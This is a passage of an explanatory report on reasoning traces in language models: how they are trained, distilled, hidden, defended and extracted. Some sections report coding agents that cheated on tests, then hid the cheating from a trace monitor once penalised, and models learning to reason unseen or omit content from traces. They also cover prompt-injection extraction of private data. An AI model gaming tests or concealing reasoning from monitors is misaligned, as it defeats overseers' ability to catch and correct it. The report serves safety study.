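Qin and colleagues' attempt illustrates the difference. They thought o1's backtracking looked like a search through a tree of possible steps, so their plan relied on tree search and a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the result. Both were reasonable guesses, but nothing in the eight traces could confirm them.

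Two months after Huang and colleagues' paper, DeepSeek published a recipe that used neither step scoring nor tree search. *DeepSeek-R1* lists both among the company's unsuccessful attempts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct. Scoring steps with a model also invites reward hacking, in which the student learns to get higher scores without reasoning better. Tree search failed because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, while a chess player has only a few dozen legal moves. DeepSeek also struggled to train a second model to identify promising branches.

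Reinforcement learning with simple, fixed rules worked. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), these rules checked the reply's format as well as its answer, and a final stage for R1 also rewarded helpfulness and safety. That stage used neural networks to judge replies, a method DeepSeek had avoided in the reasoning stages because of reward hacking.

R1 shows that a developer could achieve strong reasoning without the methods that Qin and colleagues had inferred, but none of this proves that they were wrong about o1. OpenAI has said that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it hasn't said what the rewards were.

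| Feature | Could outsiders infer it from traces? | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting problems, checking and backtracking | Yes | o1's eight sample traces |
| More reasoning on harder problems | Yes | The same traces |
| o1's use of reinforcement learning | No | OpenAI's announcement |
| R1's rewards | No | DeepSeek's paper |
| R1's order of training stages | No | DeepSeek's paper |
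| Failed approaches | No | DeepSeek's paper |

Different training methods can produce similar text. Qin and colleagues' model wrote phrases such as "Wait a second" because they had trained it on examples assembled from search trees. DeepSeek-R1 wrote them after reinforcement learning, and its distilled students learned them from R1's outputs. A reader with three such traces could not reliably tell which model wrote which.

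Traces can still contain weak clues about how a model was trained. R1-Zero's traces mixed English and Chinese, which is consistent with training that rewarded correct answers but not readable prose. But an outsider could equally have attributed the mixing to the languages in its earlier training.

Other laboratories could learn more about training a model from scratch from DeepSeek's publication than from a collection of traces. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face says that other groups' replications suggest the recipe works well without copying OpenAI's outputs. But the paper does not establish where all of R1's ability came from. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* notes that the base model learned from web data that may have included other companies' model outputs.

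### Traces that misstate how the model reached its answer

A trace is also an unreliable guide to the reasoning itself. One example that Qin and colleagues print from their own model asks for *a* + *b*, given that

$$(3t^2 + 5t + a)(4t^2 + bt - 2) = 12t^4 + 26t^3 - 8t^2 - 16t + 6$$

The model correctly found that *b* = 2, then made an arithmetic error and got *a* = −3.5. It compared this with the *t* term, which requires −10 + *ab* to equal −16. With its values the sum is −17, but the model wrote that it "checks". The constant term then showed that *a* was wrong, and the model used that term to correct *a* to −3, giving the right answer of −1. It never found the arithmetic error. Anyone who took the trace at face value would credit the model with two checks, although only the second caught the wrong value.

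Training can make traces misleading in more serious ways. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes agents that had to complete a program so that it passed a set of tests. Some cheated, and often said so in their traces. One agent wrote that it could define a function to skip all the tests, then did so. OpenAI then lowered the agents' reward whenever a second model monitoring their traces detected a plan to cheat. These agents cheated somewhat less, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. In one example, the agent discussed in its trace how a counter in the program should behave, then replaced the test with a line that always passed.

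The monitor in that experiment saw only the trace, not the agent's actions, which made this kind of concealment easier to learn. Still, the experiment shows that a trace can look like honest work on a problem while the model does something else.

A model may also leave reasoning out because it no longer needs to write it down. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported tests of how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no visible working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

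This may eventually make traces less useful for distillation too. If a strong teacher skips every step it can do without writing it down, its trace will have larger gaps, which a small student may be unable to fill.

### System instructions, safety rules and private data

A trace can reveal information the model was given, as well as how it reasons. A deployed model usually works with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that runs it, which users don't normally see. It may also have read emails, medical records or search results. When the model works through a request in writing, it may need to restate any of these.

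A trace can reveal how a model applies its safety rules. The abstract of *OpenAI o1*, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, says that its models can reason about the company's safety policies in context. This helps a model decide whether a policy covers an unusual request. But a trace that quotes the policy and explains which detail triggered a refusal would also help someone rephrase the request to avoid the refusal. A trace may also include dangerous material that the model then decides to leave out of its answer.

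*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) studied how models acting as personal assistants handle private data. Their traces frequently contained sensitive information about the user. The models accidentally included some of it in their final output, and attackers could extract more through prompt injection, planting instructions in text that the model reads. Giving the models more room to reason made their answers more cautious, but their traces revealed more private data.

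*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extends this work to confidential records about other people. Qwen3 8B, a small model, leaked protected information in 55% of its answers with reasoning off and 42% with it on. But with reasoning on, 65% of its replies exposed protected information in the answer or the trace, including 23% that did so only in the trace. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked a record in an answer, though half its replies exposed one when traces were counted. Google's Gemma 4 did much better, exposing information in 16% of replies for the 12-billion-parameter version and 3% for the 31-billion-parameter one.

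Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Most of the models reasoned in English, so they sometimes reproduced German, French or Italian records in translation. A filter that matched only the original wording would miss the translations.

The harm depends on who reads the trace. A user who sees their own address in it is not harmed, but other customers can be if a company's public chatbot has access to their records and reveals them in a trace. Private data can also leak when someone collects traces to train another model. Hiding traces from users prevents the first kind of leak, unless someone finds a way around it. The company may still keep the traces in its logs, where they need the same protection as the original records.

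### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's traces

*Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) quotes the explanation OpenAI gave on the day it released o1 for hiding the model's reasoning traces. The company hoped to read traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. It said this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train the traces to follow its policies or please users. It did not want customers to see such unfiltered text, and it also cited user experience and "competitive advantage".

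Willison, a software developer, took the last phrase to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train on reasoning it had paid to develop. He objected to the whole policy because developers would pay for reasoning tokens they couldn't see and would have less chance of finding out why a complicated prompt went wrong.

The safety argument for hiding traces is missing a step. A company could in principle leave traces alone during training and still publish them, with a warning that they may be rude or wrong. But publication would create pressure to change them. If an embarrassing trace made the news, or a lawyer worried about what one might contain, the company would have a reason to train the model to write more acceptable ones. The experiment with the cheating agents shows why that is risky.

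The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) declines to recommend public disclosure for this reason. The Forum is an industry body whose members also have a commercial interest in hiding their traces, so its support for hiding them carries limited weight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, comes from a more mixed group that includes academics, independent safety researchers and laboratory staff. They suggest that visible traces would let users report problems, but they share the worry about pressure to make traces look safe and make no recommendation.

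Their caution seems justified, because the size of this pressure is unknown. DeepSeek published R1's traces in full, but that does not show how publication would affect the training of later models. As OpenAI noted in 2025, a summary or cleaned-up version from a separate model would remove some of the pressure. It would also protect the company's training material. The safety and commercial motives therefore favor the same policy, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each one mattered.

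### Hidden traces as possible trade secrets

Hiding traces may also strengthen a developer's legal position. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj (2026) considers whether distillation takes any property that US law protects. He rules out copyright, because an AI system cannot be an author and its outputs are protected only if they involve enough human authorship. Patent law is also a poor fit, because training on a model's replies does not by itself copy a patented method.

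Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Ordinary answers are unlikely to qualify, because a legitimate user could get any one of them, however many a distiller collects. A developer might argue that the scale matters, since distillers use thousands of fake accounts and so learn far more than any normal customer. The best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a public website. But that case concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code, and Sokhansanj doubts that it applies to distillation.

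Hidden traces are different because the developer keeps them from customers. Sokhansanj writes that the case would change if distillers could obtain full nonpublic reasoning chains or the model's probabilities for each token. He saw no evidence of this in July 2026, but the blog post *What Is Reasoning* mentions an August 2026 paper that showed how to extract traces from closed models.

He does not say that a developer would win such a case. The developer would still have to show that its protections were reasonable, and a defendant could point out that a few well-chosen prompts had got past them. Ownership could also be unclear, because a trace about a customer's unpublished design may contain the customer's secrets as well as any of the developer's. The argument would not help a company that shows its traces to every user, since it has made no effort to keep them secret.

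### Uses of visible traces

The details in a trace that a rival might exploit also have legitimate uses. A user can see when the model misread an instruction, relied on the wrong document or guessed a missing number, and can then fix the prompt instead of retrying without knowing what went wrong. In the algebra example above, a careful reader would spot the false check even though the final answer was correct.

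This benefit is easy to overstate, since people in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment did worse with full traces than with answers alone. Traces are probably most useful to someone who already suspects a problem and wants to find its source, such as a developer who is debugging, and least useful to someone who reads them for reassurance.

Researchers depend heavily on reasoning traces. Much of the research on trace distillation uses models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ because their traces are public. Korbak and colleagues add that reading traces helps researchers notice when a test has gone wrong. From the score alone, researchers could not tell whether a model failed because of a bug in the test environment, recognised a question from its training data, or realised that someone was testing it.

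The strongest evidence that traces help people oversee AI systems comes from comparing monitors. In OpenAI's programming experiments, a monitor that read an agent's trace and actions caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions. During one training run, the agent discovered two tricks that worked in nearly every environment, and OpenAI's staff noticed and fixed the bugs that allowed them. *Monitoring Monitorability* also finds that reading traces works better than watching actions alone, and that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. Today's leading models can generally be monitored this way, but not perfectly.

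Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why monitoring a model's reasoning trace works. On some hard tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down because it cannot finish them otherwise. On easier tasks, it may do so out of habit. Monitoring is more dependable in the first case, since a model can lose a habit. Even then, the trace may include only the harmless part of the reasoning, or use words in a way that people can't interpret.

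Both supports are weakening. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are eroding. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are eroding faster than they expected. Models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and they have become better at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that traces will become harder to monitor as models improve. It links better unwritten reasoning to better base models, and greater control over the trace to reinforcement learning and to training on text from other models.

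### Hidden from the public or hidden from auditors

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* separates three oversight tasks: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A developer can do all three without publishing its traces. It can also give an outside body access under a confidentiality agreement, and that body would need far fewer traces than a distiller. Taylor and colleagues' findings come from testing models before release, and they had to read the models' reasoning to measure how well the models could leave content out of it.

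Hiding traces from auditors is a separate decision from hiding them from the public, and much harder to defend. Concern about copying justifies secure access and strict limits on what an auditor can take away, but not restricting the auditor to answers or summaries, since a summary may omit the passage that matters.

Selective access still has drawbacks. The developer chooses who gets it, so a university group that might have asked a different question may never see the traces. A customer that runs its own agents on a hosted model can watch what they do, but it has to rely on the developer's monitor to check their hidden reasoning for a plan to cheat.

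## How developers protect traces and how well it works

The largest American developers protect their models' reasoning traces mainly by hiding them and showing a summary. This stops rivals from copying the traces word for word, but training on the summary and the written solution together can still improve a student model. Researchers have also found ways to alter a visible trace so that a person can still read it but a student model learns less from it. So far, these methods either make the answers users get much less accurate or have been tested only against weak attempts to undo them.

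### From full traces to summaries

OpenAI hid o1's traces from the day it announced the model. Several competitors showed theirs at first and later stopped. The table lists what each company offered around each model's release, except the last row, which describes models on sale in September 2026. An API is the interface through which other companies' programs use a model.

| Date | Developer and model | What users received |
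|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1 | A summary in ChatGPT, no reasoning text through the API |
| December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | The trace, in Google's AI Studio |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | The full trace, in the chat app and through the API |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, o3-mini | A more detailed summary in ChatGPT |
| February 2025 | xAI, Grok 3 | The trace, with some parts obscured |
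| February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The full trace, apart from passages flagged for safety |
| May 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 | A summary |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 4 | A summary of long traces, short ones in full |
| July 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | No reasoning text through the API |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | A summary |

For a few months in early 2025, anyone could read traces from several leading commercial models. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said at Grok 3's launch that the company obscured some of the reasoning to keep others from copying the model. DeepSeek can no longer hide R1's traces, because anyone who has downloaded the parameters can generate as many as they like.

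The last row comes from *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. Claude's summaries were the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest, while Gemini's included a lot of checking. All three companies still return the full written solution because customers pay for it.

### Rebuilding traces from what remains visible

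Zhang and colleagues tested how much a student can still learn from such output. Their method, trace inversion, gives a second model the question, the written solution and any summary. This model generates a long synthetic trace that could have led to the solution, and the student trains on the trace followed by the solution. The inverting model learns the task from a model whose traces are public, which was DeepSeek-R1 in one version of the experiment and a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 in another.

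The researchers first treated R1 as if its traces were hidden, then compared the synthetic traces with the real ones. When the inverting model had learned only from the weak model, its traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for R1's, and scored 53 out of 100 for shared tokens. A model untrained for the task wrote only about 1,000 tokens but still scored 35, because any two discussions of the same problem share many words. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the method recovers R1's actual reasoning. The researchers had no real traces to compare for GPT-5.4 mini, the commercial target.

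A distiller cares more about what a student learns from the synthetic traces. The table gives results for two students, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MATH500 and on JEEBench, a set of science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Training text | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 71.2% | 16.6% | 28.3% |
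| GPT-5.4 mini's written solutions | 13.0% | 68.4% | 6.3% | 27.6% |
| The same with its summaries | 16.4% | 19.8% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| Inverted traces, method learned from weak model | 48.3% | 73.2% | 16.8% | 31.6% |
| Inverted traces, method learned from R1 | 52.4% | 76.0% | 19.9% | 43.7% |
| Weak model's own traces | 48.8% | 63.2% | 11.3% | 19.7% |
| R1's own traces | 59.6% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 43.7% |

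Llama scored 42.1% on MATH500 before this training, 52.4% after training on inverted traces, and 16.4% after training on the summaries and solutions. Most of the 36-point gap between the last two scores comes from the summaries and solutions, which lowered Llama's score by about 26 points, while the inverted traces raised it by about 10. Similarly, Qwen's 31.6% on JEEBench is 12 points above its score after training on the weak model's own traces but only 3 points above its score before training.

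Summaries are evidently very poor training data. Perhaps the student models learned to state a plan without carrying it out, since GPT-5.4 mini's summaries tend to describe steps and leave out their results. This protects developers only against distillers who use the summaries unmodified.

It is also unclear from the results whether the students learned anything from GPT-5.4 mini itself. Llama scored higher on both benchmarks with R1's own traces, which are free to collect, than with the inverted traces. Qwen gained about four points on MATH500 from inversion and nothing on JEEBench. GPT-5.4 mini and R1 are about equally strong (91.4% and 91.6% on MATH500), so the students had little to gain from the hidden model that R1 could not supply.

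The trial against R1 is a better test because R1, the hidden teacher, was far stronger than the weak model that supplied the examples. Qwen went from 28.3% to 36.3% on JEEBench with inverted traces and to 43.7% with R1's real ones. Llama went from 42.1% to 50.2% on MATH500 with inverted traces and to 59.6% with the real ones. In both cases, inverted traces produced roughly half of the gain that hiding the real traces was supposed to prevent. They helped little or not at all on programming problems, but R1's real traces did not help Llama on those either.

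Withholding the summaries as well would reduce the gain somewhat. With GPT-5.4 mini as the target and R1 as the source of examples, inversion from written solutions alone lowered scores by 2 to 5 points. Two of the four scores fell to about the untrained student's level. The other two stayed above it, most clearly Qwen's 41.6% on JEEBench, although some of that gain could come from R1's style of reasoning.

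Replies are cheap to collect at this scale. Zhang and colleagues paid $173 for 10,000 from GPT-5.4 mini. With 5,000 replies, Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH500, which is worse than with no training, but with 15,000 it scored 80.8%. The method may not be robust, though, because it did poorly when *TraceForge* tested it with a different teacher and student.

### What further training does to the gap

Nearly all studies of these protections test the student right after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious distiller would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning, and that this changes the result.

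They used an off-the-shelf model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to expand summaries and solutions into approximate traces. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' inverting model, it had no special training for this. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with visible traces, so they could train one copy of the student on the approximate traces and another on the real ones. Right after distillation, the copy trained on approximate traces scored lower. After the same reinforcement learning, the two copies scored essentially the same on the harder mathematics benchmarks, and both beat a copy trained only with reinforcement learning.

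The likely reason is that distillation widens the range of problems a student can sometimes solve, and reinforcement learning makes it solve them reliably. Yue and colleagues had found this pattern earlier, and these experiments repeated it. Rough traces are good enough if they lead the student to occasional successes, which reinforcement learning can then build on.

The same approach worked on commercial models. Researchers have sometimes recovered protected traces, and providers have changed their systems in response. Recovered traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini let Javaheri and colleagues compare students trained on expanded summaries with students trained on full traces. For both models, the students trained on expanded summaries performed about as well. There was no full-trace group to compare with the students trained on Gemini's expanded summaries.

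Every student that went through both stages had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and all the tests were in mathematics. The main comparison also leaves out the easier GSM8K benchmark, where expanded summaries sometimes caused more forgetting than full traces did. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in nearly every case, the reverse of DeepSeek's result with R1 as the teacher. A 14-billion-parameter teacher has much less capability to transfer than R1, so trace quality may have mattered less here than it would with a frontier model as the teacher.

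Summaries may still be worth having because they reportedly keep passwords and other secrets in a trace from reaching the user, as Javaheri and colleagues note.

### Choosing words that make bad lessons

A company that wants to show its traces could try to make them less useful for training, which is called anti-distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method, which changes how the teacher picks each token. Among the tokens the teacher might reasonably write, the method favours those that would harm a student trained on them.

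The company does not know which student a distiller will use, so it measures the harm on a stand-in, a small model of its own. Let $P_T(x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives to a possible next token *x*. The method samples from

$$P'(x) \propto P_T(x)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(x)}$$

where τ is the usual sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and λ is the strength of the defence. The term Δ(*x*) estimates how much worse the stand-in would become at a chosen task, such as a mathematics benchmark, if it trained on that token.

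Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, with τ = 1. Training on the first would not harm the stand-in, so its λΔ is 0, while λΔ for the second is 0.7. The second token's weight is multiplied by e^0.7, or about 2, which raises its probability to 57%. A reader might find either token acceptable, but over hundreds of tokens, these choices add up to a trace that harms a student trained on it.

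Calculating Δ directly would require a trial training step for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut. They make a copy of the stand-in and shift its parameters slightly, by a step of size ε, in the direction that most increases its errors on the task. Then

$$\Delta(x) \approx \frac{\log P_{\text{worse}}(x) - \log P_{\text{stand-in}}(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

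For small steps, the tokens that would make the stand-in worse are the ones that a slightly worse version of it is more likely to write. The method therefore only needs to run these two small models alongside the teacher.

In the original experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. It normally solves almost 90% of GSM8K. With the defence on, it could still solve 70%, while a Llama student trained on its traces did worse than with no training. Making the teacher's output more random could also ruin the student's performance, but only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to about 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of about 40% for the student when the teacher's accuracy drops by 20%.

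Few customers would accept a model that gets a fifth more of its answers wrong, and the protection can also garble the traces. At a setting where the teacher solved 82% of problems, one sample trace about a girl saving for a wallet is easy to follow, apart from a stray remark about "Stingy Betty". At 71%, a trace about a painter's sales begins by repeating the word "fiber" and apologizing for being unable to help with painting charges. The solution that follows is correct, so a test that scores only final answers would miss this kind of damage.

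Such traces are also easy to spot. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) examined the method's output on MATH at a fairly strong setting and found that 41% of the tokens were repetition and about 88% of the traces hit the length limit before finishing. When a simulated distiller asked each question four times and kept the best reply, its student's score rose from 7.9% to 11.0%.

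### Training the defence into the teacher

Running extra models beside the teacher takes time and memory. On one test machine, antidistillation sampling took 89 seconds for a batch of replies that the teacher alone finished in 26, and needed almost twice the peak memory. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which reports these measurements, presents a method that does the work once, in advance. That method took 32 seconds and used hardly any extra memory.

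One method attaches an adapter to a finished teacher and trains only the adapter. The adapter adds a correction to the teacher's score for each possible next token, and the developer can turn this correction up or down without retraining. Training pulls the corrected predictions towards two targets. The first is the teacher's normal predictions, which keep the text accurate and fluent. The second is the predictions of a stand-in student whose parameters the researchers have shifted to make it worse at imitating the teacher.

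Each goal produces its own gradient. If $g_u$ is the gradient for usefulness and $g_a$ the one for anti-distillation, training follows $g_u + w\,g_a$, with

$$w = \max\left(0,\; \kappa - \frac{g_u \cdot g_a}{\lVert g_a \rVert^2}\right)$$

The fraction measures how far the first goal already serves the second. The researchers set κ to 0.5, so a fraction of 0.3 gives a weight *w* of 0.2. A fraction of −0.3 means that the goals conflict, and the weight rises to 0.8. Without such a rule, keeping the text fluent could cancel the defence, or the defence could ruin the text.

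The table compares the adapter with antidistillation sampling on GSM8K at four strengths, with results averaged over three runs. The student, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 43.5% before training.

| Strength | Adapter: teacher | Adapter: student | Sampling: teacher | Sampling: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 89.4% | 56.1% | 89.2% | 60.5% |
| Second | 83.0% | 52.2% | 84.5% | 56.3% |
| Third | 79.9% | 47.7% | 79.1% | 50.8% |
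| Strongest | 68.2% | 39.2% | 66.3% | 40.4% |

The adapter protects traces better than sampling does at similar levels of teacher accuracy, and its text is more fluent. At the third strength setting, an automatic judge gave its traces 88 out of 100 for fluency, against 65 for sampling. But neither method gives much protection without degrading the teacher more than customers would tolerate. At the weakest setting, a student trained on the adapter's traces scored 56.1%, only slightly below the 57.5% it reached with undefended traces. Even when the teacher had lost about 10 points, the student still improved on its starting score. Only the strongest setting removed the benefit of distillation, and its results varied widely between runs.

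On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the defence never came close to that. The student scored 25.6% before training, about the same as guessing, and 47.0% after training on the most heavily defended traces. The result also depends on the student. At the strongest GSM8K setting, a student from the Qwen family still reached 67.7% when trained on the adapter's traces, compared with 54.3% when trained on traces from antidistillation sampling.

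A distiller can undo part of the effect by discarding suspicious traces. Dao and colleagues simulated this by discarding the 20% of traces that the distiller's own base model predicted least well. In a single run at the strongest setting, this raised the student's score from 34.2% to 44.6%, slightly above its score before training. For antidistillation sampling, the same filter raised the score from 38.6% to 41.3%. The adapter's damage seems concentrated in fewer traces, which makes it easier to remove.

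An earlier method, DOGe, retrains the teacher's final layer instead of adding a new part. When Dao and colleagues reproduced it, some versions of the teacher fell to about 31% accuracy. The usable versions solved 83% to 87% of the problems, but students trained on their traces still scored 55% to 57%, so these versions offered very little protection.

### Editing traces after the teacher has finished

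Changing the teacher's choices as it writes can disrupt its own reasoning. A company can avoid this by editing the trace after the teacher finishes. Ma and colleagues had a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite each trace without changing its final answer. Another model searched for the rewriting instruction that most harmed a set of stand-in student models. The instruction it found asked for a dense, formal and highly technical style that a non-specialist would struggle to follow.

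Rewriting the traces hurt students much more than any of the sampling methods did. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.7% after training on the original traces and 8.6% after training on the rewritten ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 74.9% to 13.6%, far below its score without this training. Training on the answers alone did not avoid the loss. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%.

That last figure makes the method look better than it is, because gpt-oss-120b is better at math than the 7-billion-parameter teacher and corrected some of its mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger one to do the rewriting. When gpt-oss-120b served as both teacher and rewriter, its accuracy stayed about the same (93.5% before and 93.3% after), while the student's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. When the 7-billion-parameter model rewrote its own traces, the student's accuracy fell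 from 57.7% to 30.2%. The protection is weaker in both cases, but still substantial.

The reason the rewriting works is unclear. Obscure vocabulary can't be the whole reason, because when Ma and colleagues told the teacher to write in that style from the start, students learned almost as well as from normal traces. The rewriter may compress the argument and drop small steps that the student needs.

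How much the rewriting hurts users is also uncertain. A language model rated the rewritten traces 3.8 out of 5 for overall quality, against 4.0 for the originals and 2.7 for antidistillation sampling. But technical prose is unlikely to lower a language model's rating, and the rewriting instruction was designed to confuse non-specialists. A customer who reads a trace to find where a calculation went wrong might well prefer a plain summary.

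Two attempts to get around the rewriting made students even worse: paraphrasing the traces with a program called Parrot, and using a training method that gives more weight to the most informative steps. A well-equipped distiller would first try other methods, such as paraphrasing with a strong language model or adding reinforcement learning after distillation, which the study did not test. Since the rewritten traces are supposed to keep the original meaning, a capable model could probably turn many of them back into something clearer.

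Hartman and colleagues' own method, TARS, deletes sentences instead of rewriting them. It builds on evidence that a few sentences in a trace, known as thought anchors, have an outsized influence on the rest. To find them, TARS identifies parts of the teacher's attention mechanism that repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences, then scores each sentence by how much attention it gets from text several sentences later. TARS first deletes sentences in which the model expresses doubt, makes a plan or checks its work. It keeps most of the calculations and always keeps the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy cannot change.

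On most of the mathematics tests, students did worse as the researchers deleted more of the chosen sentences. Deleting the same number at random did much less harm. This agrees with the earlier finding that students need to see how one step leads to the next. But the effect is not reliable. Deletion did not lower the students' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or the smallest Llama student's score on MATH, which was already very low.

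Asking the same question several times did not help distillers against TARS. With ten sentences deleted from each trace, a small student scored 11.9% on MATH, and picking the longest of four replies gave the same result. Against antidistillation sampling, a similar effort got the distiller a slightly lower score, 11.0%. But sampling cut the teacher's accuracy on the training problems to 36%, while TARS left it at 56%.

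TARS is supposed to be hard to notice, and at low strength it is. Removing five sentences lowered an automatic judge's rating of MATH traces from 4.6 to 4.3 out of 5. Removing 30 lowered it to 2.6, and GSM8K traces, which are shorter, fell to 1.1. Hartman and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the edited text can differ statistically from the teacher's normal output. If the method removes *k* separate passages, each token depends only on the *m* tokens before it, and no token ever has a probability below γ, then

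$$D_{\text{KL}} \leq k\, m \log \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

where the left-hand side is a standard measure of how easily a test could tell the two kinds of text apart. The formula supports the idea that removing fewer passages is safer, but it guarantees very little. With *k* = 10, *m* = 100 and γ = 0.001, the limit is about 6,900, while a value of 5 would already allow almost perfect detection.

The judge's ratings also don't measure one harm to readers. A sentence such as "Maybe I misread the second condition" adds nothing to the calculation, but it shows a user where to look for a mistake. TARS removes these sentences first, so the trace looks more confident than the model was. This makes it less useful to anyone who reads traces to decide whether to trust the answer.

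### Defences against a distiller who adapts

Reinforcement learning is a problem for these methods too. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling to a small Qwen teacher at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by a relative 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with one trained on clean traces, and did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. The strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but mostly because the teacher had become useless.

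Nobody has run the same test on rewritten traces, TARS or the adapter. Rewriting could be more durable because it leaves students so far behind. But a distiller could compare the student before and after distillation, notice the damage and start again from the undamaged copy. The distiller would then lose some time and computation, but none of the ability the student had before.

A general weakness of the published results is that they don't test attackers who try to get around the defences. *DistillGuard* (2026), which compares several kinds of defence, describes its measurements as upper bounds on the protection for this reason. A real attacker could check the answers with other software, test the API to find out which defence is in use and adapt its strategy.

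Some protections are meant to prove copying after it happens rather than prevent it. Ma and colleagues also used their rewriter to hide a watermark, a meaningless association between two strings of characters, in 10% of the traces. A model trained on those traces tends to complete the first string with the second. With five test questions, the researchers detected the watermark every time in a Llama student with 8 billion parameters, with no false positives. Near-certain detection in a smaller Llama student took 20 questions. The watermark survived paraphrasing and filtering, but it is unclear whether it would survive if a distiller rebuilt the traces from scratch.

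Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any change to individual replies can solve the problem, because a mathematician and a distiller who ask for the same proof need the same steps. Leaving some out would hurt both, and the mathematician could switch to a competitor. They see more promise in looking at many requests together, although a distiller can spread its questions over many accounts. Lossless anti-distillation sampling, a method Hartman and colleagues describe, is meant to counter this by linking the random choices behind replies to similar questions from different accounts. Each customer still gets a normal reply, but a distiller with a thousand accounts collects much less variety than it would otherwise.

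## Campaigns to extract reasoning and the dispute over their effect

Since February 2026, American AI companies and US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, often through fake accounts. The evidence that somebody collected the outputs is fairly detailed, though nearly all of it comes from the accusers. Much less is public about how far those outputs improved any Chinese model. Hidden reasoning traces were only one of the alleged targets.

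### The February accusations

OpenAI made the first accusation in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, which said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* (2026). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recounts allegations that DeepSeek employees wrote programs to collect outputs automatically and disguised where their requests came from. Google reported at about the same time that it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning.

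Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese companies.

| Accused company | Exchanges | Requests for reasoning | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Writing out the reasoning behind a finished answer | Grading answers against a rubric; politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
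| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | In a later phase, attempts to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | None described | Coding and tool use |

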